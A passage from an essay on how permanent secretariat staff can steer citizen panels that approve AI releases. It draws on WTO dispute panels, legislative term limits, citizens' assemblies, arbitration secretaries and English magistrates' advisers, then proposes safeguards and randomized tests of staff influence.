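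If members serve for three cases, a panel of 27 could replace nine members after each case or all 27 after every third case. Replacing everyone together should produce fewer reversals unless veterans strongly influence newcomers, and it spares first-time members from arguing with veterans. Staggering the terms keeps some members who remember the last case. An approval body could start by replacing everyone together and holding a handover meeting, then try staggered terms on some panels and use duplicate cases to see whether the veterans make enough difference to justify staggering.

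## How a permanent secretariat can become the decision-maker

When every member of a panel leaves at once, only the permanent staff, or *secretariat*, remember the last case. An approval body needs them to prepare cases, brief panels, keep the register and perhaps draft decisions. Good staff can make panels much more consistent. But they also know more than the members and choose what the members read first, so they may end up making the decision themselves, while outsiders see only that successive panels agree.

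### What permanent staff add

A staff member who worked on system A can tell the June panel that the March members spent half a day misreading a table of test scores, a detail nobody would think to put in a written decision. One who has read 40 past decisions will notice when a draft misquotes the approval standard or relies on a test that evaluators have retired. Staff can also give every panel the same kind of briefing, so that one doesn't read a table of scores while another watches a live demonstration.

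Staff may care about consistency more than anyone else in the institution. Pieter Jan Kuijper used to direct the legal division of the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose temporary panels rule on trade disputes between governments. In *Some Remarks on “Who writes the Rulings of the World Trade Organization?”*, he recalls constantly worrying about consistency between panels because he didn't want the WTO to appear to treat similar cases differently. An approval body would want staff who shared that worry, but the WTO is also the best-documented case of staff gaining power over the people they were supposed to assist.

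### From three lawyers to ninety staff

A WTO panel normally has three members, who serve part-time and for a single dispute. Many are current or former trade diplomats. An Appellate Body, whose members served four-year terms, used to hear appeals, but it stopped functioning in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments.

The WTO inherited this system from an earlier trade agreement, the GATT, whose members distrusted lawyers. Roessler (2015), in *The role of law in international trade relations*, recalls that his colleagues laughed when he asked at a staff meeting, soon after he joined in 1973, why the GATT had no legal division. Robinson (2015), in *Legal work in the GATT, 1969–91*, says the GATT hired him for his legal background but gave him no legal title, apparently because governments did not want a group of lawyers at headquarters.

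Panels of diplomats then made some bad legal mistakes. In 1976, one panel found that the tax systems of the United States, France, Belgium and the Netherlands all broke the rules, and governments took five years to settle the resulting quarrel. A 1981 panel caused more alarm when it rejected an American complaint about Spain's limits on domestic sales of soybean oil.

GATT's *Minutes of Meeting* (1981) record that the United States no longer wanted a finding against Spain, but objected to the panel's report because it feared that the panel's interpretations would become law for everyone once governments adopted it. For example, the panel had defined "like products" as "more or less the same product", whereas earlier decisions had weighed several factors case by case. Even Spain, which had won, expressed concern about the ruling, and governments rejected it. A citizen panel could cause a similar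 problem by carelessly defining which AI releases count as alike.

The following year, governments gave the GATT's staff the job of assisting panels on legal questions, and a legal office of three lawyers soon began work. Pauwelyn and Pelc (2022) argue in *Who Guards the “Guardians of the System”?* that this was a deliberate compromise. In their account, governments could have appointed professional judges but preferred diplomats, who would be sensitive to governments' interests, and wanted lawyers nearby both to help the panelists and to stop them from making mistakes.

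The WTO's three legal divisions grew from 37 staff at the end of 1999 to 90 at the end of 2018, and their share of all WTO staff doubled from 7% to 14%. New disputes did not increase to match. Governments filed 30 in 1999, 17 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Disputes may have become more complicated, which would justify some of the growth, but each panel still had only three members, while the team assisting it could have more than ten.

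### Eight ways staff influence a ruling

Pauwelyn and Pelc identify eight things that WTO staff do in a dispute. The table pairs each with the closest equivalent in an approval body for AI.

| What WTO staff do | Equivalent for a citizen panel |
|---|---|
| Propose panelists to the two sides, and advise the WTO's head when they can't agree | Little, if a lottery chooses the members |
| Approve the number of days for which panelists claim pay | None, if members receive a fixed payment |
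| Set the timetable and working procedures | Decide when a panel hears a case and how long it spends on each criterion |
| Write the issues paper | Write the issues paper |
| Draft the panel's questions to the two sides | Draft questions for the developer and evaluators |
| Advise on technical matters such as economics | Explain what the test results mean |
| Attend hearings and take part in private deliberations | Answer members' questions while they deliberate |
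| Draft the ruling | Draft the reasons |

Choosing members by lottery and paying them a fixed amount would remove the first two of these powers, which matter a good deal at the WTO. The WTO's head now appoints the panel in more than two-thirds of disputes, after consulting senior legal staff. A panelist who hopes to serve again, or to be paid for extra days, has a reason not to annoy the staff who are supposed to be assisting. The secretariat would keep the other six powers, which would probably be stronger over people who had never read a safety evaluation.

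The most important of them is the *issues paper*, a staff memo that panelists receive before they first meet to discuss the case. It summarizes the facts and arguments, lists the questions to decide, and sets out the treaty rules and past rulings that staff consider relevant. Panelists are free to ignore it, but both sides file enormous amounts of material, many panelists have other jobs, and some are not working in their first language. A point that staff leave out may therefore never come up. The two sides never see the paper, so they can't complain about an omission.

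Technical advice can have a similar effect. In a dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, a panel attached to its report more than 150 pages of technical objections to the complaining countries' economic evidence. Australia had not raised those objections, and the complainants had no chance to answer them. Honduras, one of the complainants, blamed a "ghost expert", apparently inside the secretariat. The Appellate Body ruled that the panel had treated the complainants unfairly. An AI developer could likewise have no chance to respond if a staff engineer privately told a panel that a test was unreliable.

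The WTO's guidance implies that staff do much of the work. It allows a panelist 34.5 paid days per case, although a case takes an average of 454 days from the panel's appointment to its final report. Its task list allots three to five days for reviewing drafts but none for writing them.

### Why each precedent widens the gap

WTO rulings do not formally bind later panels, but panels and the Appellate Body have usually followed them. Thomas Graham, who chaired the Appellate Body, said in his farewell speech that this practice "made it more important to know the past than to think anew". He thought it gave power to the people who knew the past best, such as the staff.

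If an approval body decides ten cases a year, a staff member who has been there from the beginning will have worked on 50 decisions after five years, while a new panel member will have worked on none. If each decision took an hour to read, reading all 50 would take more than the five days that members had for a case in the earlier example. After ten years, a new member would have 100 decisions to read. A register helps because anyone can search it, but newcomers will ask the staff which entries matter.

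Measures to keep decisions consistent can make staff more powerful. When panels must follow earlier decisions or explain why they depart from them, they depend on whoever can tell them what those decisions were and what they meant.

The secretariat's influence can also reinforce itself. Staff tend to cite rulings they helped write, which makes reports longer and gives the next panel more to learn. Pauwelyn and Pelc suggest that long, heavily referenced reports also lead governments to file longer arguments, so the panel needs more help from staff.

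Staff gained power over decisions at the Appellate Body even though its members served longer terms. In its early years, members did most of the drafting, and staff sat behind them during discussions. But members came and went while the staff stayed, and members under pressure from a 90-day deadline began asking staff for issues papers and handing over the drafting. Eventually the staff moved to seats at the main table. In December 2019, the body's chair complained that the staff director had tried to guide members toward rulings the director agreed with. The chair called for his resignation but lacked the power to dismiss him.

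Alan Wolff, a trade lawyer who later became the WTO's deputy head, predicted much of this in 1995, within months of its founding. He warned the US Senate that the staff advisers' authority would probably grow because they would stay from year to year while panelists served only now and then.

In 2005, a panel on a shipbuilding dispute issued findings about subsidies that repeated, nearly verbatim and without attribution, those of a different panel whose report had come out two weeks earlier. The shipbuilding panel would normally have finished drafting before the earlier report was public, so Pauwelyn and Pelc infer that staff had made the two match. Two panels with different members gave the same answer to the same question, which is the consistency an approval body wants. But outsiders can't tell whether the shipbuilding panel thought the question through or accepted what the staff gave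 it.

### Who writes the rulings

Most evidence about the staff's role comes from interviews and memoirs. Pauwelyn and Pelc, in *WTO Rulings and the Veil of Anonymity*, looked for evidence in the text of the rulings instead. They used disputes from 1995 to about 2005, because after that the WTO stopped publishing the names of the staff assigned to each case. They analyzed only the legal reasoning in each ruling, not the summaries of facts and arguments.

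Pauwelyn and Pelc first compared every pair of reports, 5,146 in all, using a score for how much vocabulary two texts share. If staff do the writing, two reports should be more alike when the same staff member worked on both than when the same panelist did. Sharing a staff member had about three times the effect of sharing a panelist. When they allowed for the subject of the dispute, only the effect of sharing a staff member remained.

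The second method resembles the tests scholars use on anonymous historical texts. Pauwelyn and Pelc collected academic articles that panelists and staff had written alone, removed trade jargon, and profiled each person's writing habits using short strings of words or letters. They then checked whose profile each ruling resembled most. Only 23 disputes had enough articles for this. Four versions of the test gave 69 clear results in total, of which 62 matched a staff member and 7 matched a panelist.

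When Pauwelyn and Pelc tested people against reports on cases they had not worked on, the method wrongly named them as authors only 1.4% of the time, which suggests that it detects more than a house style shared by everyone at the WTO. The sample may understate the staff's role, because it includes only disputes whose panel chair had published at least two academic articles, and such people are probably more willing to write than the average diplomat.

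Staff also seemed to write more in the disputes that mattered most. Pauwelyn and Pelc found that when an outside government had declared an interest in the trading system as a whole, and not only in its own trade, authorship scores were higher for staff (a correlation of 0.40) and lower for panelists (−0.52). Staff scores were also higher in cases with more legal claims. Later rulings cited cases with high staff scores more often, although that correlation was weak.

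These patterns come from a small sample, and hard cases may simply need more help. But if the same thing happened in an approval body, staff would have the most influence on the first case about outside tools, which every later panel would have to consider.

### Whether writing is deciding

Several people who know the WTO well think Pauwelyn and Pelc make too much of this. *Are the Fingerprints of WTO Staff on Panel Rulings a Problem?*, a reply in the same journal, objects that the tests detect writing style but cannot show who came up with the ideas or what panelists and staff said to each other. For example, when a clerk drafts an opinion after a judge has said exactly how to rule, the opinion will be in the clerk's style even though the judge made the decision.

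Pauwelyn and Pelc rightly accept that drafting a ruling is not the same as deciding it, but they argue that wording matters when later panels study every phrase. For years, WTO panels have applied terms, such as "calibration", that appear nowhere in the treaties and came from the drafting of particular rulings. Their study provides good evidence that staff chose the wording of rulings, but little evidence that they decided which side won.

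Marceau and Venkataraman (2022), in *Unmasking the Phantom of the Opera*, defend the staff's role more broadly. Marceau has worked in the secretariat, so she knows how it operates but is not neutral. They say staff must carry out a panel's instructions even when they disagree, and panelists contribute to staff performance reviews. They also say at least 22 of the 27 people who have served on the Appellate Body had a legal background. The staff propose panelists, but the two sides can reject them or agree on others. Governments also decide what panelists earn.

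Marceau and Venkataraman add that governments value the staff. During staff shortages, the secretariat suggested that several disputes go ahead without its help, and each time governments preferred to wait. This is good evidence that governments trust the secretariat, but it also suggests that panels can hardly work without it, which was Pauwelyn and Pelc's concern.

Kuijper rejects the idea that staff mechanically repeat the past. Panels and the Appellate Body disagreed for years over "zeroing", a disputed way of calculating whether imports are unfairly cheap, even though staff assisted both. He also points out that the highest courts in many European countries rely on permanent, anonymous civil servants. Their judges work full-time and are often more experienced than their assistants, so the assistants don't dominate. He thinks the WTO should appoint Appellate Body members full-time, pay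 panelists much better and leave the staffing as it is.

The WTO's experience should worry anyone designing citizen panels, because his remedy of full-time, highly experienced members would mean that the panel no longer consisted of ordinary citizens serving in rotation. The reply that governments intended the staff to have influence is also weaker for citizen panels. Governments created the WTO's legal office to monitor panelists, whereas citizens are chosen by lottery so that they can make the decisions.

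*Old New Dispute Secretariats* argues that WTO staff do much the same work as staff at other international tribunals, including drafting. But Pauwelyn and Pelc think WTO staff have more influence, because the adjudicators are part-time and often not lawyers, and because staff join in their private deliberations. Citizen panelists would have less expertise than the adjudicators at any of these tribunals, and would serve for less time than most of them.

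### Term limits in American states

If influence passes to whoever stays longest, it should also have shifted away from legislators when American states limited how long they could serve. In the early 1990s, 21 states adopted such limits, which began forcing legislators out of office in 1996. Other states had no limits, so the two groups can be compared.

In an early book based on a survey of state legislators, Carey, Niemi and Powell found that power appeared to be moving away from majority party leaders and toward governors "and possibly legislative staffers". *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, a later study by Carey, Niemi and colleagues, is based on a 2002 survey of legislators in all 50 states. Term limits had taken effect in 11 of those states by then. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* draws on that survey and on reporting from state capitals. It names governors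 and executive agencies as the big winners and attributes their gains partly to legislators' inexperience and lack of relevant knowledge.

Michigan had the shortest and strictest term limits. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* concludes that they weakened the legislature in its dealings with the executive branch and did not end cozy relationships with lobbyists. The council expected more than half of all legislators to be new to their chamber in January 2019. It blames the severity of the limits more than the idea of term limits, and says that longer terms would help.

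These findings support part of the WTO story. Newcomers lost influence to more experienced people, but the evidence is much stronger that they lost it to governors and agencies than to the legislature's own staff. Surveys also measure who legislators think has power, which may differ from who actually changes laws. States that adopted term limits may already have differed from the others.

The comparison suggests that an approval body should watch for influence from others besides its secretariat. A government laboratory that tests every system, or a developer that applies several times a year, would also know far more than new members. The gap would be wider than in Michigan, where even the strictest term limits allowed legislators years in office. Legislators can also ask their parties for advice and hire their own assistants, while a citizen who serves for a few weeks would probably have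 to ask the secretariat.

### Organizers of citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies are much closer to approval panels in their membership, but researchers know less about the power of their staff. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) examines Ireland, which has held a constitutional convention and five citizens' assemblies on 18 topics. The prime minister appoints a chair to run the discussions and a secretary to lead the civil servants who organize them. The chair and secretary turn the government's general instructions into a program of meetings and decide when to involve the members in planning it.

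Critics worry that chairs affect the outcome by choosing the experts. Others say that relying on civil servants discourages new methods, or that the government's control of the agenda prevents an assembly from seriously challenging the government. International guidelines recommend that organizers be independent of the authority that commissioned the assembly, which is hard to reconcile with appointment by the prime minister.

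In interviews for Saintraint's research with Jane Suiter, the civil servants argued, reasonably, that the public already trusts them to run core public institutions, so it should not be controversial for them to run assemblies. Saintraint also notes that Ireland lacks practitioners of its own, that hiring British contractors would be politically sensitive, and that handing the work to private companies might weaken public institutions.

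Chairs and secretaries have also used their position to improve the assemblies. They obtained payment for members, brought random selection in-house, opened some assemblies to non-citizen residents, and added an advisory group of people with direct experience of the subject. Staff who remembered what had gone wrong before were well placed to make these changes.

Saintraint describes who controls which choices but does not measure whether a different chair or different experts would have changed a recommendation. The Irish assemblies gave advice that politicians and voters could reject. If an approval panel's decision took effect directly, no later vote could correct for a slanted briefing.

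### How far a briefing could move the result

A citizen panel's size does little to stop the secretariat from steering it if every member reads the same briefing. One stubborn diplomat could block a consensus on a WTO panel of three, and a panel of 25 citizens has more stubborn people and a wider range of experience. But averaging their votes only cancels out individual quirks, so a bias that the briefing gives every member would remain.

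Suppose 55% of the public would support a release after a neutral briefing, but only 45% would after one that dwells on the risks. These percentages are invented. The table uses the earlier assumptions of simple majorities and independent votes.

| Members | Chance of approval, neutral briefing | Chance of approval, cautious briefing | Disagreement between two panels, either briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
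| 25 | 69% | 31% | 42% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% | 26% |
| 501 | 99% | 1% | 2% |

The cautious briefing turns a likely approval into a likely refusal on a panel of 25, and a near-certain approval into a near-certain refusal on a panel of 501. In this example, the larger panel gives more power to whoever writes the briefing. The effect is smaller when opinion is lopsided. If the cautious briefing lowered support from 70% to 60%, a panel of 25 would still approve 85% of the time, down from 98%.

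The last column is the most troubling, because the disagreement rate is the same under both briefings. A noise audit that gave two panels identical papers would therefore find no change, even though the staff had reversed the probable result. When panels rarely disagree, their consistency may come from the secretariat.

Real panel members would ask questions and argue, and the developer would object to a briefing it thought unfair, but there may be nobody to object to a briefing that favors the developer. A WTO dispute has governments on both sides, each with its own lawyers, while an application for release may have only the developer. Unless somebody has the job of arguing against approval, staff may feel obliged to do it themselves, or may not notice that nobody has.

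Permanent staff are also a better target for lobbying than members who soon leave. The staff talk to the same few companies every month and may one day want jobs there. A secretariat could therefore become too friendly to developers as easily as too cautious.

### How staff could settle the decision on B

System B differs from A only in having extra tools, such as one for making payments. Imagine Nora, who leads the secretariat's team, sat through the March deliberations on A. She remembers how worried the nine dissenters were about cyber misuse, and believes B goes too far. She has no vote and never tells the June panel what she thinks.

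Nora first chooses which comparison cases to emphasize. In the earlier example, panels had approved most of the twelve past releases with monitoring as good as B's, but refused most of the five with outside tools. Her issues paper describes the five in detail and puts the twelve in an appendix. Every figure is right, but most members come away thinking that panels usually refuse systems like B. A colleague who did the opposite could have left them thinking that panels usually approve such systems.

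She also words the question. If she asked whether B's tools create a serious danger that A did not, members would be inclined to look for one and approve if they couldn't find it. Instead, she asks whether the developer has shown that B's safeguards are adequate for a system that can spend users' money, so any doubt counts against approval. Her wording determines who has to prove what, unless the approval standard already does.

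Even the number of questions can change a panel's decision. Suppose the only real dispute is about cyber safeguards, and each member has a 60% chance of finding them adequate. A panel of 25 would approve B about 85% of the time. If Nora splits the question into one about planning attacks and one about unauthorized payments, B needs a majority on both. If members are still 60% likely to say yes to each, and the two votes are unrelated, the chance of approval falls to about 72%. Splitting the question may be sensible, since the two dangers differ, but by doing so Nora also decides how hard B's test should be.

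The panel then needs experts, and its members don't know the field well enough to suggest many. Nora remembers a fraud investigator who explained things very well to an earlier panel, and an engineer who designs payment confirmations but confused everyone within ten minutes. If she invites the investigator to every panel, which seems like good practice, their decisions will become more consistent, partly because they have all heard the same person describe the same frightening cases.

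By the time members deliberate, they have spent several days on the questions, witnesses and past cases that Nora chose. They vote 14 to 11 to refuse the release. Someone has to write down the reasons, everyone is tired, and Nora offers to draft them.

Some of the majority were worried about the payment tools alone, and others about a system that had such tools and was also good at hacking. Nora writes that the panel refused B "because it can make payments and operate other companies' software without adequate safeguards". The members read her explanation, recognize their concern and sign.

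In September, another developer applies to release a travel assistant that books and pays for hotels. It has the same tools and safeguards as B but is very bad at hacking. Nora did not give B's hacking ability as part of the reason for refusing B, so the refusal also applies to the assistant, although the June panel never discussed such a system. The September members will probably ask Nora what the June panel meant.

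## Limiting the secretariat and testing its influence

Nora influenced the refusal of system B by choosing which past cases to stress, how to word and divide the questions, which experts to invite, and how to phrase the reasons. She had no vote, so denying staff a vote would not have stopped her. An approval body needs a separate control on each of these choices. Every control takes time or money, and each leaves staff some other way to sway the panel.

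### Before the panel meets

The body can start by assigning staff to cases by lottery. If six people can lead a team, the person who led on A has a one-in-six chance of also leading on B, so nobody can count on influencing a whole series of similar releases. A lottery also lets auditors compare how panels decide under different leaders, which they can't do if the most cautious leader always takes the most dangerous systems.

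Assigning staff by lottery can leave a case without the right expertise, since an engineer who understands payment tools may be busy reviewing a homework tutor when B arrives. The body could draw only from people qualified in the subject, but the lottery achieves little if just two staff members understand network attacks. It also achieves nothing if one person revises everybody's work. Pauwelyn and Pelc quote a press report that the staff director of the WTO's Appellate Body read and revised every issues paper.

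The next control is to publish the issues paper. The WTO keeps its issues papers secret, but an approval body could send the paper and the names of the staff who wrote it to the developer a week before the panel meets, then give members the developer's reply. B's developer would have noticed that Nora had put the twelve most helpful cases in an appendix.

But a developer will correct only the slants that hurt it, so the body would also have to pay someone to argue against approval. Staff who expect complaints may write blandly, and some evidence would have to stay in a confidential annex. Publication also doesn't reveal what staff tell members in informal conversation.

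A second brief would catch some slants that the two sides miss. Independent staff, perhaps from a national audit office, would write it from the same file without seeing the first one. If the two briefs word the question differently, members will see that somebody chose the wording. If a brief takes 12 person-weeks, ten cases a year would need nearly three more full-time staff. Members would also have twice as much to read. *Old & New Dispute Secretariats* makes the fair objection that extra scrutiny of a secretariat can add an inefficient layer of administration that few people want. The body could limit the extra work by commissioning second briefs only for cases that raise a new question and for a random sample of the rest. Two teams with the same training may still share blind spots.

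### While the panel hears the case

Panel members should be able to call their own experts. A panel that heard Nora's fraud investigator could ask for an engineer who designs payment confirmations. Each extra witness might take half a day of the panel's five, so the body would need a limit, perhaps two per case. Members who don't know the field will still be tempted to ask staff whom to call, so a scientific academy could keep a list of qualified people from which the panel draws names by lot. Some of those witnesses would explain things badly, but the same persuasive person would not appear before every panel.

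Members also need to search the register themselves, using search terms they agreed on from their private notes. This takes longer than reading entries that staff have selected, and staff can still influence the search when they teach members how to use the system.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada gives panelists another source of help. Under the *Rules of Procedure for Chapter 31 (Dispute Settlement)*, published by the US trade representative's office, each panelist may hire one assistant for research, translation or interpreting, at a fifth of a panelist's pay. The agreement's secretariat has a mostly administrative role. One assistant per member would be far too many for a citizen panel of 25, but one or two researchers hired for a single case would give members someone to consult who had no stake in earlier decisions. These researchers would also know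 less about those decisions than the permanent staff.

The same rules bar panelists from discussing a pending case with the outside experts who advise the panel. An approval body couldn't adopt that ban, because citizens need to question experts. It could instead require citizens to question experts, including the secretariat's own engineers, only in recorded sessions, and allow the developer to respond to what was said.

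Members should then vote privately on each criterion before staff recommend anything. This takes about an hour and lets auditors see who changed their vote after the recommendation. People may stick to an answer once they have written it down, which is a reason to keep the first votes secret from other members. Members will already have spent several days with the staff's briefing, so the vote can't show what they would have thought without it.

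Staff can influence a panel even if they are forbidden to make recommendations. Nora never told the panel what she thought, but she put her opinion into the issues paper. If staff have to state their view openly and sign it, members can argue with it and the developer can reply.

### Deliberating and writing the reasons

Trade treaties and arbitration rules set different limits on the secretariat's role in the last stage, when the deciders talk in private and somebody writes down the result.

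| Body | Staff or assistants at private deliberations | Their help with the decision |
|---|---|---|
| WTO panels | Attend and take an active part | Usually write the first draft |
| EU–Ukraine arbitration panels | May attend if the arbitrators agree, but not take part | None with drafting |
| US–Mexico–Canada panels | May attend if the panel finds it necessary, but not take part | Research and translation |
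| International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) tribunals | A secretary may attend and take notes | Legal research, and drafts of the factual parts |
| English magistrates' courts | An adviser may join to give legal advice, and tells the parties what it was | Helps to word and record the reasons |

The agreement between the European Union and Ukraine is the strictest on drafting, because it makes the ruling the arbitrators' exclusive responsibility and forbids them to delegate it. Pauwelyn and Pelc note that it also distinguishes being present at deliberations from taking part in them. *Annex 31a* of the agreement between Britain and New Zealand uses nearly the same words about deliberation.

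It would be hard to keep staff silent if they attended a citizen panel's meetings. Someone will ask whether an earlier panel faced the same problem, and even a shrug from the staff member who knows will tell the panel something. It would be better for staff to wait outside and answer written questions, and for the developer to see both the questions and the answers before the final vote. Each exchange might delay the panel by an hour or two, and staff would still choose how to phrase the answer.

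The ICC, whose tribunals settle commercial disputes, has relaxed its rules on tribunal secretaries. In 1995 it barred administrative secretaries from influencing decisions "in any manner whatsoever", according to Pauwelyn and Pelc. Under guidance the ICC (2026) issued in June, a secretary may attend deliberations, research the law, and draft procedural orders and the factual parts of an award. The arbitrators must review these drafts, read the file themselves, and never delegate a decision. The ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) now include the ban on delegation and hold secretaries to the same standards of independence and impartiality as arbitrators.

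The law firm Pinsent Masons says that this turns earlier guidance into formal rules, and that some people call the secretary a "fourth arbitrator". In London's main arbitration court, a tribunal needs the parties' express agreement before it can use a secretary.

Whoever drafts the facts can influence the decision. A summary of B that begins with the payment tools prepares the reader for a refusal, while one that begins with the monitoring prepares the reader for an approval. The ICC's most useful safeguard is to bar its own permanent staff from serving as secretaries. Each tribunal instead appoints someone for the case after consulting the parties, so a secretary can't use the job to guide one tribunal after another. This works for the ICC because its tribunals settle separate private disputes and have little need to agree with each other. An approval body that copied the rule would lose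 some of the consistency it hired staff to provide.

A citizen panel could write an outline of its decision before staff draft the text. Members would agree on the votes, the decisive reason and any question they want to leave open, and put these in their own words. Staff would turn the outline into readable text and mark every change of substance, and members would vote separately on the sentence that gives the decisive reason. For B, an outline would have recorded the majority's two different worries, and the refusal would not have covered a travel assistant that can't hack.

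This would probably add a day when members are already tired and want to go home. Their wording may also be less exact than Nora's, and an ambiguous sentence can lead later panels to disagree. Staff could point out the ambiguity, but should offer at least two ways to resolve it so that they don't choose the meaning themselves.

### The legal adviser in English magistrates' courts

Keeping staff away from the substance of a decision works best when the deciders are experts. A UN commission's 2016 notes on arbitration, which Pauwelyn and Pelc quote, exclude secretaries from decision-making. They add that when a tribunal is made up entirely of non-lawyers, which is rare, its secretary may have to give legal advice. English magistrates' courts have a detailed version of that arrangement. Most magistrates are volunteers without legal qualifications who usually sit in threes. They decide guilt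 and sentence in less serious criminal cases, with a legal adviser beside them.

*The Criminal Procedure Rules* require the adviser to give magistrates any legal advice they need, even if they do not ask for it. This includes advice on earlier decisions that bind them and on the steps they should follow to reach their own. The prosecution and defense may respond to the advice. If the adviser gives advice outside the courtroom, the adviser must tell the parties what it was. The adviser also helps the magistrates word their reasons if necessary, but may not announce a verdict or sentence.

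*Criminal Practice Directions* (2015) stated the limit on the adviser's role most clearly. An adviser could remind magistrates of the evidence but "must not play any part in making findings of fact". Private advice was provisional until the adviser had repeated it in open court and the parties had commented. New rules took over this subject in 2023, as *A Guide to the Criminal Procedure (Amendment No. 2) Rules 2023* (2023) explains.

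The most useful part of this model for an approval body is the duty to speak up. If the June panel misread the decision on A, a staff member would have to correct it, and the developer would hear the correction. This keeps much of the benefit of permanent staff without letting them argue for a result in private.

Advisers can still influence how magistrates see a case. Under the original version of *The Criminal Procedure Rules 2020* (2020), the adviser had to tell them before the hearing what the prosecutor alleged and what the *parties* said was in dispute. An issues paper could likewise list the disputed questions in the words of the developer and the person arguing against approval.

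The line between law and fact is harder to apply to AI releases. Staff should have no say in whether B's monitoring stops enough attackers, because that is a question of fact. They can quote the March panel's decision to show whether it left the question about tools open, because that is a matter of record. But whether outside tools count against a release depends on what the approval standard means. In a magistrates' court, the adviser would give an opinion on a question like that, but in an approval body this would leave the most important questions to staff. Staff should instead set out the possible readings, note which panels have adopted each one, and let the members choose. This will sometimes produce less consistent answers than a firm opinion from staff would.

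Magistrates also sit regularly for years and can learn when to question an adviser, while citizens who serve on one to three cases get little practice. The English rules set out what advisers may do, but they don't show how often magistrates simply follow their advisers.

### Moving staff without losing their memory

Athens rotated almost all of its officials, including some of its clerks. In *Against Nicomachus*, a prosecution speech from about 399 BC, the speechwriter Lysias mentions in passing that nobody could serve twice as under-clerk to the same magistracy. He was attacking an opponent, but the jurors would have known whether the rule existed, so he had little reason to invent it.

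The ban applied only to the same magistracy. An under-clerk could apparently move to another group of officials, so the city could keep experienced clerks without letting any of them become indispensable to one office.

Nicomachus, the man on trial, was a former under-clerk whom the city had put in charge of writing up its laws. The prosecution said that he stretched a four-month job to six years and took money to insert some laws and remove others. Opposing litigants supposedly came to court with contradictory laws that he had given them. The charges may have been exaggerated, but whoever keeps an approval body's register would be in a similar position, so the body should log every change to the register and let outsiders keep copies.

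A modern version of the Athenian rule would stop anyone from leading two cases in a row about the same developer or the same kind of system. A stricter rule would limit how long people can work for the secretariat, but this would hardly reduce the staff's advantage in knowledge over panel members. With ten cases a year and a six-year limit, the most experienced staff member would have worked on 60 cases, compared with 100 for someone who had stayed ten years, while a panel member might serve for only three.

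Term limits might do more to keep secretariat staff from getting too close to developers, but they could also backfire. Someone who has to leave in the sixth year may start thinking about a job with a developer in the fifth. A two-year ban on taking such jobs after leaving would help, though it would make AI engineers harder to recruit. Developers' lawyers would face no term limit, so they could gain influence as staff leave. When term limits forced Michigan legislators out, influence moved to people outside the legislature who stayed.

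The most serious objection to rotating staff is that it destroys the institutional memory they were hired to keep. *Old & New Dispute Secretariats* describes trade disputes outside the WTO where panels had little permanent support. Two panelists in a case between the European Union and South Korea complained that they had to build their support system "from scratch". In a case between the United States and Guatemala, the office in charge, part of Guatemala's economy ministry, contributed to delays and discrepancies. An approval body that regularly replaced its whole staff could expect similar trouble.

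Moving people between cases avoids most of this loss because they still work for the body. The person who led on A could answer written questions from B's team, and the answers would go into the file. Because the team might not know what to ask, the body could also have A's leader read any draft that relies on A and report misquotations in writing, without commenting on the result. A's leader could still have a little influence by choosing which misquotations to report, but the developer would see the comments.

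### A randomly selected body to oversee staff

Someone also has to deal with staff who break these rules. Panel members leave too soon to do it, and the head of the secretariat may be one of the rule-breakers. In his 2013 article "Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition", former Vermont legislator Terrill Bouricius proposed dividing lawmaking among several bodies chosen by lot. One would oversee the process and the staff but have no say on the laws themselves.

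An approval body could draw such an oversight group from former panel members, who would recognize a slanted briefing. The group could hear complaints, review a sample of issues papers and, if necessary, dismiss the head of the secretariat, a power that the chair of the WTO's Appellate Body lacked. It should not be able to change approval decisions, or developers would treat it as a court of appeal.

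Twelve people meeting six days a year would serve only 72 days in total. The harder problem is that they would depend on others to tell them what the secretariat had done. If the secretariat prepared their papers, Nora could shape an investigation into herself. They would need at least one outside investigator and evidence of influence that doesn't depend on anyone's account.

### Testing whether staff change decisions

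A high rate of agreement between staff and panels does not by itself show who influenced whom. If panels reach the result that staff favor in 95% of cases, the staff may be controlling the panels, predicting their decisions accurately, or recommending whatever they expect members to accept. Some agreement also happens by chance, especially if staff and panels both approve most applications.

To measure the staff's influence, the body has to vary at random whether panels see the staff's view. In every case, the staff would write a recommendation to approve or refuse and give it, sealed, to the oversight group's investigator before the body draws the panel. Once the staff had finished the issues paper, the investigator would draw lots to decide whether the panel sees the recommendation. Two-thirds of panels would see it after their first private vote, and the other third would decide without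 it.

The order matters because staff who knew that a recommendation would stay sealed could put more of their opinion into the issues paper. The paper would still have to contain every relevant fact, so the group that doesn't see the recommendation would still get all the safety information.

Over 60 cases, 40 panels would see the recommendation and 20 would not. Suppose 38 of the 40 agree with it, or 95%, and 14 of the 20 do, or 70%. Because a lottery separated the groups, the 70% is an estimate of how often panels would have agreed anyway. The gap of 25 percentage points is the estimated effect of seeing the recommendation. Its standard error is

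√(0.95 × 0.05 / 40 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 20) ≈ 0.108,

or about 11 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 46 points. If the recommendation made no difference, chance would put six or more of the eight disagreements in the withheld group only about 1% of the time. Auditors could be fairly confident that staff recommendations change some decisions, but not whether they change a few or nearly half.

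Most of the uncertainty comes from the small withheld group. Withholding the recommendation from 40 panels and showing it to 20 would reduce the standard error to about 9 points, if the agreement rates stayed the same. A body with ten applications a year would still need six years to collect 60 cases. Auditors could learn something sooner from individual votes. If a panel's vote moves from 13-12 in favor to 20-5 after it reads a recommendation to approve, the decision is the same but seven people have changed their minds. Discussion also changes minds, so the auditors would have to compare this shift with the shifts on panels that saw no recommendation.

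A gap near zero would not show that the secretariat has no influence. If agreement were 95% in both groups, the staff might be excellent forecasters, or the issues paper might have persuaded members before any recommendation arrived. To test the paper's effect, two teams would each write an issues paper and seal a recommendation, and a lottery would decide which paper the panel reads. The informative cases are those where the teams recommend opposite results. If the papers have no effect, about half of the decisions in these cases should match the recommendation of the team whose paper the panel read. Over 20 such cases, a split of 15 to 5 or more in either direction would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

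If the teams disagreed in one case out of four, the body would need 80 applications to get 20 disagreements. Using past files and mock panels would be quicker, perhaps as part of the noise audits. Organizers could also advise some mock panels to approve a system and others to refuse the same one, which would be wrong in a real case.

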